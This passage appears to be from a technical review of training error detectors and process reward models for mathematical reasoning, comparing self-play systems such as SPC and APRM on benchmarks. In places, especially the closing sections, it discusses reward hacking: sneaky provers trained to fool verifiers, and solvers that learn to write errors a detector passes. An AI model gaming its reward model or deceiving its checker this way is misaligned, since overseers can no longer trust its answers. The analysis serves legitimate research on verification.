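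The loss of accuracy nearly disappeared. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and its translations 56.9%, while the prover in Kim and Lee's own version of the single-prover game reached only 22.3%. The faithful translator had little accuracy to lose, because its prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so the comparison is less impressive than it looks. The single prover also couldn't work through the problem before writing its explanation, which Kim and Lee name as another possible cause of its low score.

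Kim and Lee did not test with people whether the translations were easier to check, which matters more. In an example they print, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the problem asks for the total. The solver correctly adds 42 and 126 to get 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translation is much shorter. It works out the 126 and then gives the answer as 168, leaving out the addition. The sneaky translation is almost the same but gives the answer as 126. A reader has to do the missing addition to tell which one is right, and a label based on the final answer cannot penalise the omission.

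### Opponents that try to be right

Other systems train a detector together with a solver that is not trained to deceive it, so the detector learns from natural errors. In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the detector, called a discriminator, reads the solver's reasoning in slices of about 320 tokens and marks each one sound or unsound. The solver's reward is the share of its slices marked sound, plus 1 if its final answer is right.

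The discriminator has no reliable labels for individual slices. Part of its reward comes from agreeing with the final answer, which means accepting every slice of a solution that ends correctly and rejecting every slice of one that doesn't. If one bad slice out of ten ruins the answer, up to nine of the ten labels are wrong. The reward gives twice as much weight to distinguishing the solver's slices from those of reference solutions, as in a generative adversarial network. This can reward the discriminator for rejecting sound reasoning just because it recognises the solver's style. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the discriminator on judgements by OpenAI's o4-mini before the game, which probably helps keep it focused on errors.

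One of their examples shows what a natural error can look like. A solver looking for numbers that equal $a^2 - b^2$ for positive whole numbers $a$ and $b$ claims that every odd number and every multiple of 4 works. The discriminator rejects the slice because 4 would require $b = 0$, but it accepts the claim about odd numbers, even though 1 would also require $b = 0$.

Training with the discriminator raised a 7-billion-parameter solver's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 54.0% to 61.3%. The solver reached 56.3% with ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers and 58.6% with a discriminator that stayed fixed during the game, so continuing to train the discriminator added 2.7 points. That is less than one of the competition's 30 problems, although Liu and colleagues averaged over 30 runs. They do not report how well the discriminator found errors, so the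 gain shows only that its verdicts were useful as a reward.

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also uses no answer key. A single model writes 32 solutions to each problem. The most common answer counts as right and the rarest as wrong. The model then checks up to eight solutions that give the most common answer, and CoVerRL drops the problem unless most of them pass. On the remaining problems, the model trains as a verifier on equal numbers of solutions with the most common answer and with the rarest one.

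For a 7-billion-parameter model, the verifier's accuracy on 500 problems from MATH rose from 54.0% to 86.5%. But it was judging the model's own solutions, and more of these were right after training. The table compares it with a verifier that accepts everything, whose accuracy equals the solver's:

| Problems | Accept everything, before (%) | Verifier, before (%) | Accept everything, after (%) | Verifier, after (%) |
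|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 50.1 | 54.0 | 76.8 | 86.5 |
| AMC | 25.5 | 30.9 | 47.6 | 70.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 5.2 | 12.9 | 14.6 | 58.8 |

On MATH, the verifier's lead over a baseline that accepts every solution grew from about 4 points to 10, so most of the 32-point rise in the verifier's score reflects better solutions. The lead grew more on the two harder sets of competition problems. On AIME, however, a baseline that rejects every solution would have scored 85.4% after training, well above the verifier's actual score.

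Error detection, measured directly, also improved during the training of a smaller model. The share of wrong samples that the verifier filtered out rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it discarded about 5% of the right ones. Having equal numbers of right and wrong examples seems important for this. A comparison system without this balance ended up rejecting nearly every solution, although it also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

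Natural errors are realistic and change with the solver, but these systems don't search for errors that are hard to spot. In CoVerRL, the examples of wrong solutions are those with the rarest answers, many of which are probably careless slips. Wrong answers that many solutions agree on are more deceptive, but CoVerRL either drops those problems or labels the shared answer correct. A sneaky prover would be rewarded for producing such errors. In Liu and colleagues' game, the solver gets more reward when a bad slice passes, so its remaining errors may gradually become harder to catch, but its reward is higher still when it also gets the answer right.

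### Whole solutions compared with single steps

None of these systems plays both kinds of game with the same models and problems, so any comparison must be based on how the games work.

If the answer key is correct, a wrong final answer proves that a solution contains an error, which SPC's rollout test cannot guarantee. A right final answer does not prove that the reasoning is sound. Kirchner and colleagues' game counts bad reasoning as correct when it reaches the right answer, so the verifier learns to accept it. SPC mostly leaves such errors out, and APRM can label them wrong.

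A whole-solution label also doesn't show where the error is, so the verifier has to infer which part made the solution wrong. In SPC and APRM, the altered step is known, so their detectors can identify the step a solver should redo. A verifier trained on whole solutions is mainly useful for choosing between finished ones.

Labelling a whole solution takes little compute, since it needs only one attempt by the prover and a comparison of answers. SPC needs eight completions to label one planted error if it uses four rollouts from the original step and four from the altered one. APRM avoids rollouts but needs a written reference solution. The whole-solution game uses more compute elsewhere, because Kirchner and colleagues retrain both models from their starting weights in every round, and their prover writes a full solution for each attempt, while SPC's generator writes only one step.

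A prover that writes the whole solution can also make errors that a single-step generator can't. It can misread the problem in its first line and reason consistently from there, or leave out a step, as the library translation did. SPC's generator has to replace one step and fit its error to the correct working before it. But a prover chooses all the wording, which gives the verifier many more clues to who wrote the solution. In SPC and APRM, the text around the error comes from a solver or a reference solution, so only the altered step can contain clues to the generator.

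## Scores on benchmarks of step-level mathematical errors

Chen and colleagues tested SPC's critic on natural errors from three datasets in which people had marked solvers' mistakes: PRM800K's test set, ProcessBench and DeltaBench. Juneja and colleagues tested APRM's detector on part of PRM800K's test set.

### The three datasets

PRM800K's test set contains solutions to MATH problems by the same GPT-4-based solver that wrote the solutions in its training set, so a detector trained on PRM800K has seen many similar steps. The test set is also too small for testing detectors on whole solutions. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts only 90 usable solutions, because labellers stopped at the first wrong step in the later phase of the PRM800K project.

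Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench to cover harder problems and more models. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote its 3,400 solutions. Of these, 400 are for GSM8K problems and 1,000 each are for problems from MATH and two collections of competition problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Half the solutions reach the right final answer. Experts with doctoral-level mathematical training marked the first wrong step in each solution or judged the whole solution correct. They had reference solutions because they hesitated over the harder problems without them.

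ProcessBench kept a solution only if three experts, out of at most five, agreed about it. This rule excluded about 30% of solutions. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that it kept, the first three experts agreed only 48% of the time. The most disputable errors are therefore missing, so a detector probably does somewhat worse in ordinary use than its ProcessBench score suggests.

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench to test detectors on the long working of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. It contains 1,236 pieces of reasoning, averaging 4,418 tokens each, of which 562 are mathematical. Labelling every step would have taken too long, so He, Li and colleagues divided each piece into sections, 16 on average, and had graduates label those. About two thirds of the reasoning models' attempts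 to reconsider their own work were useless.

In its original form, DeltaBench requires a detector to list all the wrong sections, which are the minority. In tests by He and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo did best, with an F1 score of 40.8%. This F1 combines the share of wrong sections that the detector finds with the share of its flags that are right, so it isn't directly comparable with ProcessBench's F1.

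### SPC's version of the task

The original ProcessBench task is to find the first wrong step in a finished solution. Chen and colleagues instead gave the critic the problem and the solution up to and including a chosen step, and asked whether that step was right. Half of the chosen steps were wrong. The score is the average of error recall and correct-step recall, so guessing gives 50%.

The task was changed because the critic is meant to stop a solver at a wrong step instead of waiting for the finished solution, and the new version is a fair test of that use. It removes later steps that might expose the error, such as one that gives a negative length. But the critic also no longer has to search for the error, which makes the scores much higher.

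SPC's scores can't be compared with published ProcessBench leaderboards, because judging single steps is easier than the original task. Suppose a detector judges each step correctly 77.7% of the time, with independent mistakes. To find an error in the fourth step of a solution, it must also pass the first three, which happens with probability $0.777^4 \approx 36\%$. It passes a correct six-step solution with probability $0.777^6 \approx 22\%$. On such solutions, its F1 in the original task would be about 27. Real mistakes are not independent, so a real detector would lose less than this, but the difference is still large. A PRM trained on PRM800K reached an F1 of 56.5 in Zhang and colleagues' test of the original task, while a PRM trained on the same labels scores 69.7% on SPC's version.

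Chen and colleagues took 1,341 pairs of steps from PRM800K. Each pair has a right and a wrong step that follow the same working, so the earlier text doesn't indicate which is which. For ProcessBench, they took wrong steps from flawed solutions and right steps from correct ones, so a detector could beat chance by flagging steps from clumsy-looking solutions, without finding the error. PRM800K is therefore the better test of error detection, although its steps are the most similar to what SPC's critic was trained on.

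The ProcessBench sample may contain some wrong labels too. Chen and colleagues report 1,700 right steps, each from a correct solution, but the experts judged only 1,179 solutions to be correct. Exactly 1,700 solutions had a correct *final answer*. If Chen and colleagues used those, up to 521 of the steps labelled right came from flawed solutions, and some of those steps are probably wrong. A detector that correctly flagged them would score lower than it should.

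### Scores by round

The table gives the average recall for SPC's critic before self-play and after each round, and for three other models. Zheng and colleagues trained the PRM in the last row on PRM800K's human labels.

| Detector | ProcessBench (%) | PRM800K (%) | DeltaBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (starting model) | 62.8 | 52.8 | 48.2 |
| SPC, critic 0 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 54.9 |
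| SPC, critic 1 | 76.8 | 72.8 | 58.8 |
| SPC, critic 2 | 77.7 | 75.8 | 60.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (drafted the critiques) | 75.2 | 71.4 | 50.9 |
| PRM trained on human labels | 69.7 | 73.6 | 58.5 |

The critic improved in every round on every dataset. From critic 0 to critic 2, the gains were 6.9, 4.8 and 5.6 points, each more than three times the standard error. But imitation, which relied on human labels, had already added more, with gains of 8.0, 18.2 and 6.7 points over the starting model.

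The second round's contribution is less certain. Its 0.9-point gain on ProcessBench looks even smaller when split by source:

| Source of problems | Critic 0 (%) | Critic 1 (%) | Critic 2 (%) | Model that drafted the critiques (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.0 | 82.0 | 84.2 | 79.0 |
| MATH | 74.1 | 80.3 | 80.8 | 81.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 67.8 | 74.8 | 76.5 | 73.4 |
| Omni-MATH | 63.2 | 70.3 | 69.2 | 67.3 |

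The overall score is an unweighted average of the four rows, so the 400 GSM8K cases count as much as the 1,000 in each of the other rows. Across all 3,400 steps, critic 2 judged only about 20 more correctly than critic 1, which is within the sampling error. The second round lowered the Omni-MATH score by 1.1 points.

The second round raised the score on PRM800K by 3.0 points, which is about 2.5 standard errors even if the two critics' mistakes were unrelated. On DeltaBench, the gain was 1.7 points, only about one standard error. The second round's clearest benefit is therefore on the dataset closest to the training data, since the self-play problems also came from PRM800K.

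The evidence of generalisation is better for the first round. It raised scores by about 7 points on both OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, two collections from outside its training data, compared with 4 points on GSM8K.

On all three datasets, Critic 2 beats the model that drafted its critiques, although the two are about equal on the MATH problems within ProcessBench. It clearly leads the PRM on ProcessBench, by 8 points, but by only about 2 points on each of the others, which is less than two standard errors. The PRM was trained from a model specialised in mathematics and SPC's critic from a general one, so the comparison isn't purely between training methods.

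Chen and colleagues left out a stronger competitor, the 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on filtered labels. This PRM was already available, since He and colleagues had tested it on DeltaBench, and it beat the PRM trained on human labels by 17 points on the original ProcessBench task. The results on these benchmarks therefore don't show whether self-play produces a better detector than carefully cleaned fixed data.

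### False alarms and missed errors

An average of two recalls can rise because a detector catches more errors or because it flags fewer right steps. Chen and colleagues report the two separately for PRM800K and DeltaBench:

| Detector | PRM800K, error recall (%) | PRM800K, correct-step recall (%) | DeltaBench, error recall (%) | DeltaBench, correct-step recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPC, critic 0 | 74.2 | 67.8 | 64.0 | 45.9 |
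| SPC, critic 1 | 86.1 | 59.4 | 49.3 | 68.4 |
| SPC, critic 2 | 76.9 | 74.8 | 52.8 | 68.2 |
| Model that drafted the critiques | 75.5 | 67.3 | 46.9 | 54.9 |
| PRM trained on human labels | 72.8 | 74.4 | 26.8 | 90.1 |

Self-play made the critic miss more errors on DeltaBench, where its error recall fell from 64.0% to 52.8%. The average of its error recall and correct-step recall rose only because correct-step recall increased from 45.9% to 68.2%. On PRM800K, error recall rose by 2.7 points, which is less than two standard errors, while correct-step recall rose by 7.0 points, or about four standard errors. Over the two rounds, the critic mainly became less prone to false alarms. This matters because the method trains a generator to write errors that the critic misses, so the obvious benefit to expect is a critic that misses fewer errors.

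Critic 2 is more lenient than critic 0 on DeltaBench, but it is also better at telling right steps from wrong ones, and this improvement reduced its false alarms. If critic 0's flags were withdrawn at random until its error recall fell to critic 2's 52.8%, it would still flag about 45% of right steps, while critic 2 flags 32%.

The first round of training made the critic stricter on PRM800K but more lenient on DeltaBench. Chen and colleagues don't explain this difference, which means that a detector's strictness on short, tidy solutions doesn't reliably predict its strictness on long exploratory reasoning, even within mathematics.

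The PRM's figures show the same problem. It recognises right and wrong steps about equally well on PRM800K, but on DeltaBench it passes 90.1% of right steps and catches only 26.8% of wrong ones. Using a PRM to detect errors requires a cut-off, the score below which a step counts as wrong. He and colleagues argue that a cut-off chosen on other datasets may be unreliable on DeltaBench, and instead flag the sections that score more than one standard deviation below the average. With a cut-off suited to long reasoning, the PRM might have caught many more errors, but with more false alarms. Chen and colleagues cite the PRM's uneven recall in SPC's favour, but some of the unevenness may come from the cut-off.

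### Flags when errors are rare

All these tests use equal numbers of right and wrong steps. In real solutions, right steps are usually more common, so even a modest rate of false alarms can produce more wrong flags than right ones. If $e$ is the share of steps that are wrong, $r_w$ the error recall and $r_c$ the correct-step recall, the share of flagged steps that are really wrong is

$$\frac{e\,r_w}{e\,r_w + (1-e)(1-r_c)}$$

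If 50 of 1,000 steps (5%) were wrong, a detector with critic 2's recalls on PRM800K would flag about 38 of the wrong steps and about 239 of the 950 right ones. Only about 14% of the flagged steps would be wrong.

The same calculation for other detectors gives:

| Detector and dataset | Flags that are right, half of steps wrong | Flags that are right, 5% of steps wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SPC, critic 0, PRM800K | 70% | 11% |
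| SPC, critic 2, PRM800K | 75% | 14% |
| SPC, critic 0, DeltaBench | 54% | 6% |
| SPC, critic 2, DeltaBench | 62% | 8% |
| PRM trained on human labels, DeltaBench | 73% | 12% |

When critic 2 flags a step in long reasoning, the chance that the step is wrong rises only from 5% to 8%. The PRM's flags are more reliable, but it catches about half as many errors. Which detector is more useful depends on how common errors are and how serious a false alarm is, and average recall measures neither.

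When errors are rare, raising correct-step recall improves the reliability of flags more than raising error recall does. If critic 2 caught every error on PRM800K but raised as many false alarms, only 17% of its flags would be right, up from 14%. For half of its flags to be right, it would need to pass about 96% of correct steps instead of 74.8%. By this measure, the reduction in false alarms was the more useful result for self-play to produce. At these recalls, though, a flag is still better treated as a reason to check a step than as proof of an error.

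### APRM's agreement with human labels

Juneja and colleagues tested APRM's detector against the human labels on part of PRM800K's test set. They report that it had the highest accuracy, precision, recall and F1 of all the methods they compared. They show these results only in a bar chart without printed values, and don't give the number of steps or the share that were wrong.

APRM's detector ranks first on both precision and recall, which suggests that it separates right from wrong steps better than its competitors, because a detector that had merely become stricter would usually gain recall and lose precision. The test uses GPT-4's natural errors, which were absent from training, but the problems in both come from MATH, so only the writer of the steps is new. Without the numbers, readers can't compare APRM with SPC on the one dataset that both teams used, or tell whether APRM's lead is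 larger than chance would produce.

### Harder mathematics and stronger detectors

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses ProcessBench to test a new way of training PRMs. An older model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which is Zhang and colleagues' detector with filtered labels, has the best overall score in the comparison. Its largest version, with 72 billion parameters, has a ProcessBench F1 of 78.3.

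The same detector does far worse on harder problems. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 80 recent olympiad problems and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. More than three quarters of the problems require a proof or another open-ended answer. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions. They marked a step wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake or if its justification was incomplete, and 42% of the steps were wrong by this strict standard.

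Pandit and colleagues tested 29 detectors, some of which are shown in the table. Each score is the harmonic mean of a detector's accuracies on right and wrong cases. The first score is for labelling every step, and the second is for the ProcessBench task of finding the first wrong step.

| Detector | Labelling every step (F1) | Finding the first wrong step (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
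| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 42.4 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.8 | 16.0 |

The largest PRM's score for finding the first wrong step is less than half its ProcessBench score, but still better than chance. A guesser that declared half of all solutions correct, and otherwise picked one of about nine steps at random, would get an F1 of around 10. Pandit and colleagues call the PRM's score worse than random guessing because they assume that guessing would give an F1 of 50.

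Weak detectors mostly failed by approving nearly everything. The last row shows the model that SPC's critic is trained from. Its scores for labelling every step imply an accuracy of about 13% on one kind of step, presumably the wrong ones, and 84% on the other. In Chen and colleagues' test on PRM800K, the same model had the opposite bias, flagging 81.6% of wrong steps but passing only 24.1% of right ones. The prompts, problems and solvers all differed, so the cause is unclear. But a critic trained from this model could behave very differently on olympiad proofs than on PRM800K.

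In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved that an equality held at a single point and then used it as an identity between polynomials. An open model with 36 billion parameters accepted the step without mentioning the gap. The algebra in such a step could look sound, so a detector also has to check whether the argument covers every case that the claim does.

Longer reasoning helped the detectors. Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased its F1 for labelling steps from 61.5 to 74.6. With the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements made almost no difference, while longer reasoning added 11 points. SPC's critic learned from deliberately shortened critiques, which reduce the compute it needs but may limit its performance on problems like these.

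Errors by stronger solvers were also harder to catch. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found more of the wrong steps in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions than in those by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were better at solving the problems. SPC's critic was trained on altered versions of solutions by models with at most 32 billion parameters. Even if it catches those models' errors well, it could do much worse on errors by frontier models.

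Grading whole proofs is difficult even for frontier models. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) released 1,000 attempts at olympiad-level proofs, graded by human experts. A model has to sort each proof into one of four classes, from correct to incorrect, without a reference solution. The classes are about equally common, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The most accurate model in their comparison, OpenAI's o3, classified 54.0% of the proofs correctly. A version of Gemini Deep Think had the smallest average error, at 18.4% of the seven-point scale, or about 1.3 points.

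Graders do much better when they have more help and their mistakes can average out. Luong and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and grading guidelines for each problem. Its average grades for 14 solvers correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. It could therefore rank solvers well, but it still missed some high-level logical errors and marked down some correct but unconventional proofs. A detector that guides a solver through a single problem has neither a reference solution nor many proofs to average over.

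These two tests date from late 2025, and frontier models have since become much better at mathematics, so the scores above probably understate what the best detectors can do now. They still show that SPC's and APRM's results are far from the frontier. Both systems use detectors with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and neither team reports a test on olympiad proofs with every step labelled. By 2025, GPT-5, a general model, could already check much harder work than ProcessBench contains, without SPC's or APRM's training. The results for small detectors can show that self-play improves a weak detector, but not that it would improve a strong one.

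Scaling up either system would also require a new way to check labels. SPC's rollout test needs a final answer, which proofs often lack, and APRM's check is weak on the justification errors that Hard2Verify counts as wrong.

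## Effects on problem solving when the detector guides search or training

A detector can reject a solver's bad steps while the solver works on a problem, or supply the reward when the solver trains. Chen and colleagues tested the first use, and Juneja and colleagues tested both.

### Guided search

In *guided search*, the solver writes one step at a time, and the detector judges each step before the solver continues. If the detector rejects a step, the solver rewrites it up to five times, then moves on even if the detector still rejects it. In the jacket problem, rejecting "a 25% rise then adds £20" gives the solver a chance to correct the amount to £15 before the mistake affects the answer.

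Suppose that each draft is right with probability $p$, independently of earlier drafts. With $r_c$ and $r_w$ again standing for correct-step recall and error recall, the step that the solver finally keeps is right with probability of about

$$\frac{p\,r_c}{p\,r_c + (1-p)(1-r_w)}$$

For $p = 0.95$ and critic 2's recalls on PRM800K, this is 98.4%. The chance of writing ten steps without an error would rise from 60% to 85%. The critic would reject about 28% of drafts, mostly by mistake, but after a false alarm the solver usually only has to write another draft. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, similarly found that rejecting right steps mainly slows a search down, while accepting wrong ones misdirects it.

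The benefit of retrying should be smaller in practice because real drafts aren't independent. A solver that has misread a problem will probably misread it again. Retries also give a persistent error more chances to pass the critic. If all six drafts of a step are wrong and the critic passes each with probability 0.231, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.769^6 \approx 79\%$.

### SPC's results with three solvers

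Chen and colleagues used SPC's critic to guide three solvers on MATH500 (500 problems from MATH) and the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They compared the critic with the PRM trained on human labels, which ranks finished solutions instead of rejecting steps. They also combined each method with a majority vote over five solutions. Results without voting are averages of at least three runs.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, AIME (%) | Qwen2.5-32B, MATH500 (%) | Qwen2.5-32B, AIME (%) | R1-Distill-7B, MATH500 (%) | R1-Distill-7B, AIME (%) |
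|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 47.0 | 4.3 | 78.0 | 14.4 | 87.7 | 53.8 |
| PRM | 54.6 | 3.3 | 82.8 | 16.7 | 84.2 | 63.3 |
| SPC | 54.5 | 5.6 | 83.0 | 17.7 | 92.3 | 52.6 |
| Vote | 55.6 | 3.3 | 82.0 | 16.7 | 92.2 | 70.0 |
| PRM and vote | 60.4 | 3.3 | 84.6 | 16.7 | 91.8 | 73.3 |
| SPC and vote | 62.8 | 6.7 | 85.2 | 23.3 | 94.0 | 73.3 |

On MATH500, guided search raised every solver's accuracy by 4.6 to 7.5 points. A vote over five ordinary solutions did about as well without any detector. Combining SPC with the vote added another 7.2 points for the Llama solver, 3.2 for the larger Qwen solver and 1.8 for the distilled R1 model. Each accuracy score has a standard error of one to two points, so only the Llama solver's extra gain is clearly larger than chance would produce.

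The AIME results are much less informative, because each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. Chen and colleagues highlight that the Qwen solver scored 23.3% with SPC and voting, compared with 16.7% with the PRM and voting, but this is a difference of only two problems. The distilled R1 model scored 53.8% alone and 52.6% with SPC, so guided search did not help it on AIME. This may be because the model already reconsiders its own work at length, and the critic raises many false alarms on such reasoning.

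The PRM lowered the same solver's MATH500 score from 87.7% to 84.2%, so choosing a solution at random would have worked better. A detector that scores reasonably well on short solutions can therefore make a solver less accurate when it judges longer ones.

SPC also used more computation than a plain vote. At the recalls in the example above, a guided solver writes about 1.4 drafts for every step it keeps, and the critic writes an analysis of each draft. A fairer comparison would give the plain vote the same amount of computation by adding more votes.

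These results also do not show how much self-play contributed, because Chen and colleagues did not test guided search with critic 0, which was trained only by imitation. In the example above, critic 0's recalls would raise the chance of ten correct steps from 60% to 82%, compared with 85% for critic 2. Self-play mainly reduced the critic's false alarms, which do fairly little harm in guided search.

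### Why better answers are indirect evidence of error detection

A solver's accuracy can rise even if the detector finds no errors. In the table, voting alone raised the Llama solver's MATH500 score by 8.6 points. Retries can also help, although rejecting steps at random leaves average accuracy unchanged if each new draft comes from the same distribution as the first. A new draft may be more careful if the solver's input shows that the last attempt was rejected, or a restart may get the solver out of a repetitive loop.

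Chen and colleagues report no control in which a program rejects steps at random. The program would reject as many steps as the critic does, at similar points in the solutions, and the solver would get the same number of retries. Any advantage the critic kept over this program would come from choosing which steps to reject. Their PRM comparison can't replace this control, because the PRM ranks finished solutions and the solver gets no retries.

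A critic could beat random rejection by rejecting garbled or incomplete steps, without finding mathematical errors. Having people label a sample of the rejected steps would show how many were mathematically wrong.

### APRM's results and its printed averages

Juneja and colleagues allowed up to five samples per step. Their main comparison is with ReST-MCTS, whose detector was trained on fixed data. Both detectors guide the same solvers with similar amounts of computation, so this comparison tests the detector better than Chen and colleagues' does. However, the two detectors may still reject steps at different rates.

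The solvers were two open models from OpenAI and two from Google. JEEBench contains problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and AIME25 and AMC come from American mathematics competitions. Each cell shows accuracy with ReST-MCTS, then with APRM. The simple means and the average gains in the last row are recalculated from the individual scores.

| Solver | MATH500 (%) | JEEBench (%) | OlympiadBench (%) | AIME25 (%) | AMC (%) | Simple mean (%) |
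|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.6 → 91.4 | 69.1 → 70.3 | 84.3 → 89.4 | 91.0 → 94.5 | 67.4 → 70.7 | 80.7 → 83.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 91.0 → 91.0 | 68.3 → 73.0 | 84.7 → 90.4 | 91.3 → 93.6 | 66.0 → 68.0 | 80.3 → 83.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 93.2 → 91.4 | 70.3 → 74.4 | 84.3 → 90.7 | 90.6 → 91.9 | 61.2 → 60.8 | 79.9 → 81.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.4 → 80.0 | 50.7 → 53.1 | 40.3 → 44.0 | 62.6 → 65.7 | 20.2 → 21.6 | 51.0 → 52.9 |
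| Average gain (points) | −0.9 | +3.1 | +5.2 | +2.6 | +1.6 | +2.3 |

The abstract lists an average gain of 3.4 points over the strongest competing detector, but the gain calculated from the scores is about 2.3. The text also lists the largest gain as 5.3 points on JEEBench, but the gain there was about 3.1, and the largest was 5.2, on OlympiadBench. The text probably mixes up the two benchmarks' names, since an earlier draft of the passage, printed in the appendix, lists the largest gain under OlympiadBench.

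A third claim is that detectors trained on fixed data become less useful as solvers get larger. It is based on the printed averages for Gemma-3-27B, which are 72.6 for ReST-MCTS and 85.2 for APRM. No single weighting of the five columns can produce both averages, because they differ by 12.6 points and APRM's largest gain in any column is 6.4.

The printed average of 72.6 for ReST-MCTS with Gemma-3-27B is probably a misprint. The scores for the prompting methods in the same table fit test sets of 250, 250, 236, 83 and 30 problems. Weighting the columns by those sizes reproduces most of the printed averages to within 0.1, including APRM's 85.2. For ReST-MCTS it gives 82.6, which differs from the printed figure only in the first digit. The printed average for rStar-Math, another baseline with this solver, is also about nine points too low, so there may be more than one mistake.

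Juneja and colleagues write that ReST-MCTS's lead over Tree of Thoughts, a prompting method that explores several possible continuations, fell from +1.6 points with Gemma-3-12B to −7.6 with Gemma-3-27B. In the corrected figures, which are simple means, the lead instead grew from 1.3 points to 2.2. APRM's own lead over Tree of Thoughts does persist with larger solvers, at 3.1 points for the smallest and 4.4 for the largest.

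The AIME25 and AMC headings may be swapped as well. The prompting methods' scores in the AMC column are all multiples of 1/30, which fits the AIME's 30 problems, while those in the AIME25 column fit a set of 83 problems. If the headings are swapped, APRM's gains in the AMC column amount to at most one problem.

Juneja and colleagues' project page repeats both incorrect figures, 3.4 and 5.3. In a summary for ICML 2026, they still say that the biggest gains were on types of problem absent from training. The corrected figures support that more general claim. APRM did no better than ReST-MCTS on MATH500, which resembles its training data, but scored an average of 3.1 points higher on the other four sets.

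Two further comparisons help to separate the effect of a changing opponent from that of training on hard errors. APRM's simple mean was 3.3 points higher with GPT-OSS-120B, and 5.6 points higher with Gemma-3-27B, than that of a detector trained on "hard negatives". It also beat an adaptation of ARM by 7.2 and 22.0 points, respectively. ARM trains a generator to find solutions on which two fixed detectors disagree. These results favour APRM's approach, but Juneja and colleagues don't describe how they chose the hard negatives, and they had to adapt ARM from judging whole solutions to judging steps. They did not compare APRM with Zhang and colleagues' detector, which was trained on filtered labels.

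### Detectors as training rewards

Guided search doesn't change the solver. Juneja and colleagues also used APRM's detector to train Gemma-3-12B on MATH through reinforcement learning. For each problem, the solver wrote a group of 16 solutions, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. Both detector-based rewards also included a reward for a correct final answer.

| Reward used in training | MATH500 (%) | JEEBench (%) | OlympiadBench (%) | AIME25 (%) | AMC (%) |
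|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 76.8 | 43.2 | 35.6 | 53.0 | 23.3 |
| Final answer only | 80.0 | 48.2 | 40.0 | 59.8 | 21.0 |
| ReST-MCTS | 83.0 | 51.6 | 43.2 | 61.4 | 23.3 |
| APRM | 86.8 | 58.6 | 48.0 | 65.7 | 25.3 |

APRM's reward gave the best results on every set. It beat ReST-MCTS by 3.8 points on MATH500, where it had not helped in guided search, and by 7.0 points on JEEBench. This is the strongest evidence that APRM's detector helps a solver, though it comes from one solver and apparently one training run per reward.

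The difference between APRM and ReST-MCTS is a better measure of what adversarial training adds than the comparison with final-answer rewards. When all 16 solutions to a problem are correct, a final-answer reward gives them the same score and the solver learns nothing, whereas any step-level detector, including ReST-MCTS, still gives them different scores.

The scores before training are identical to those Juneja and colleagues report for a vote over five solutions by the same solver. They don't say whether the scores after training also come from a vote. If those scores don't, the improvement from training was larger than the table shows.

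Juneja and colleagues calculated each solution's step reward by adding up the detector's probabilities that its steps were right. In longer training, this could favour longer solutions, even flawed ones. Ten correct steps scored at 0.95 each total 9.5, while eleven such steps plus one obvious error scored at 0.1 total 10.55. The reward for a correct final answer works against this, but they don't report its size or whether solutions got longer.

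In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues identify summing step rewards as the main cause of *reward hacking* (raising the reward without doing the task better) with PRMs. They propose using the minimum step reward instead. Under a simple version of that rule, the flawed solution above would score 0.1 and the correct one 0.95, and adding safe steps could never raise a score.

### The solver as a new adversary

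Changing the formula doesn't solve a more basic problem. A solver can earn a high reward by writing a correct step or by writing a wrong one that the detector passes, and reinforcement learning encourages both. A solver trained against a fixed detector is therefore partly trained, unintentionally, to write errors that the detector misses, as the generator is in self-play. Unlike in self-play, the detector isn't updated to catch them.

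The solver can also find weaknesses in the detector that the generator could not reach. APRM's generator changes one step and must stay close to the original, but a solver can change its style, pad its solutions or leave out difficult steps. The prover that Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only for high scores ended up producing mostly wrong solutions. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports that a solver trained to maximise its score from a current process reward model can score almost perfectly while getting nearly all of the mathematics wrong.

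Updating the detector while the solver trains is one possible response, and it helped somewhat in Liu and colleagues' game. But the solver's new errors are natural ones, and labels for natural errors were scarce to begin with.

### Training against a known flaw

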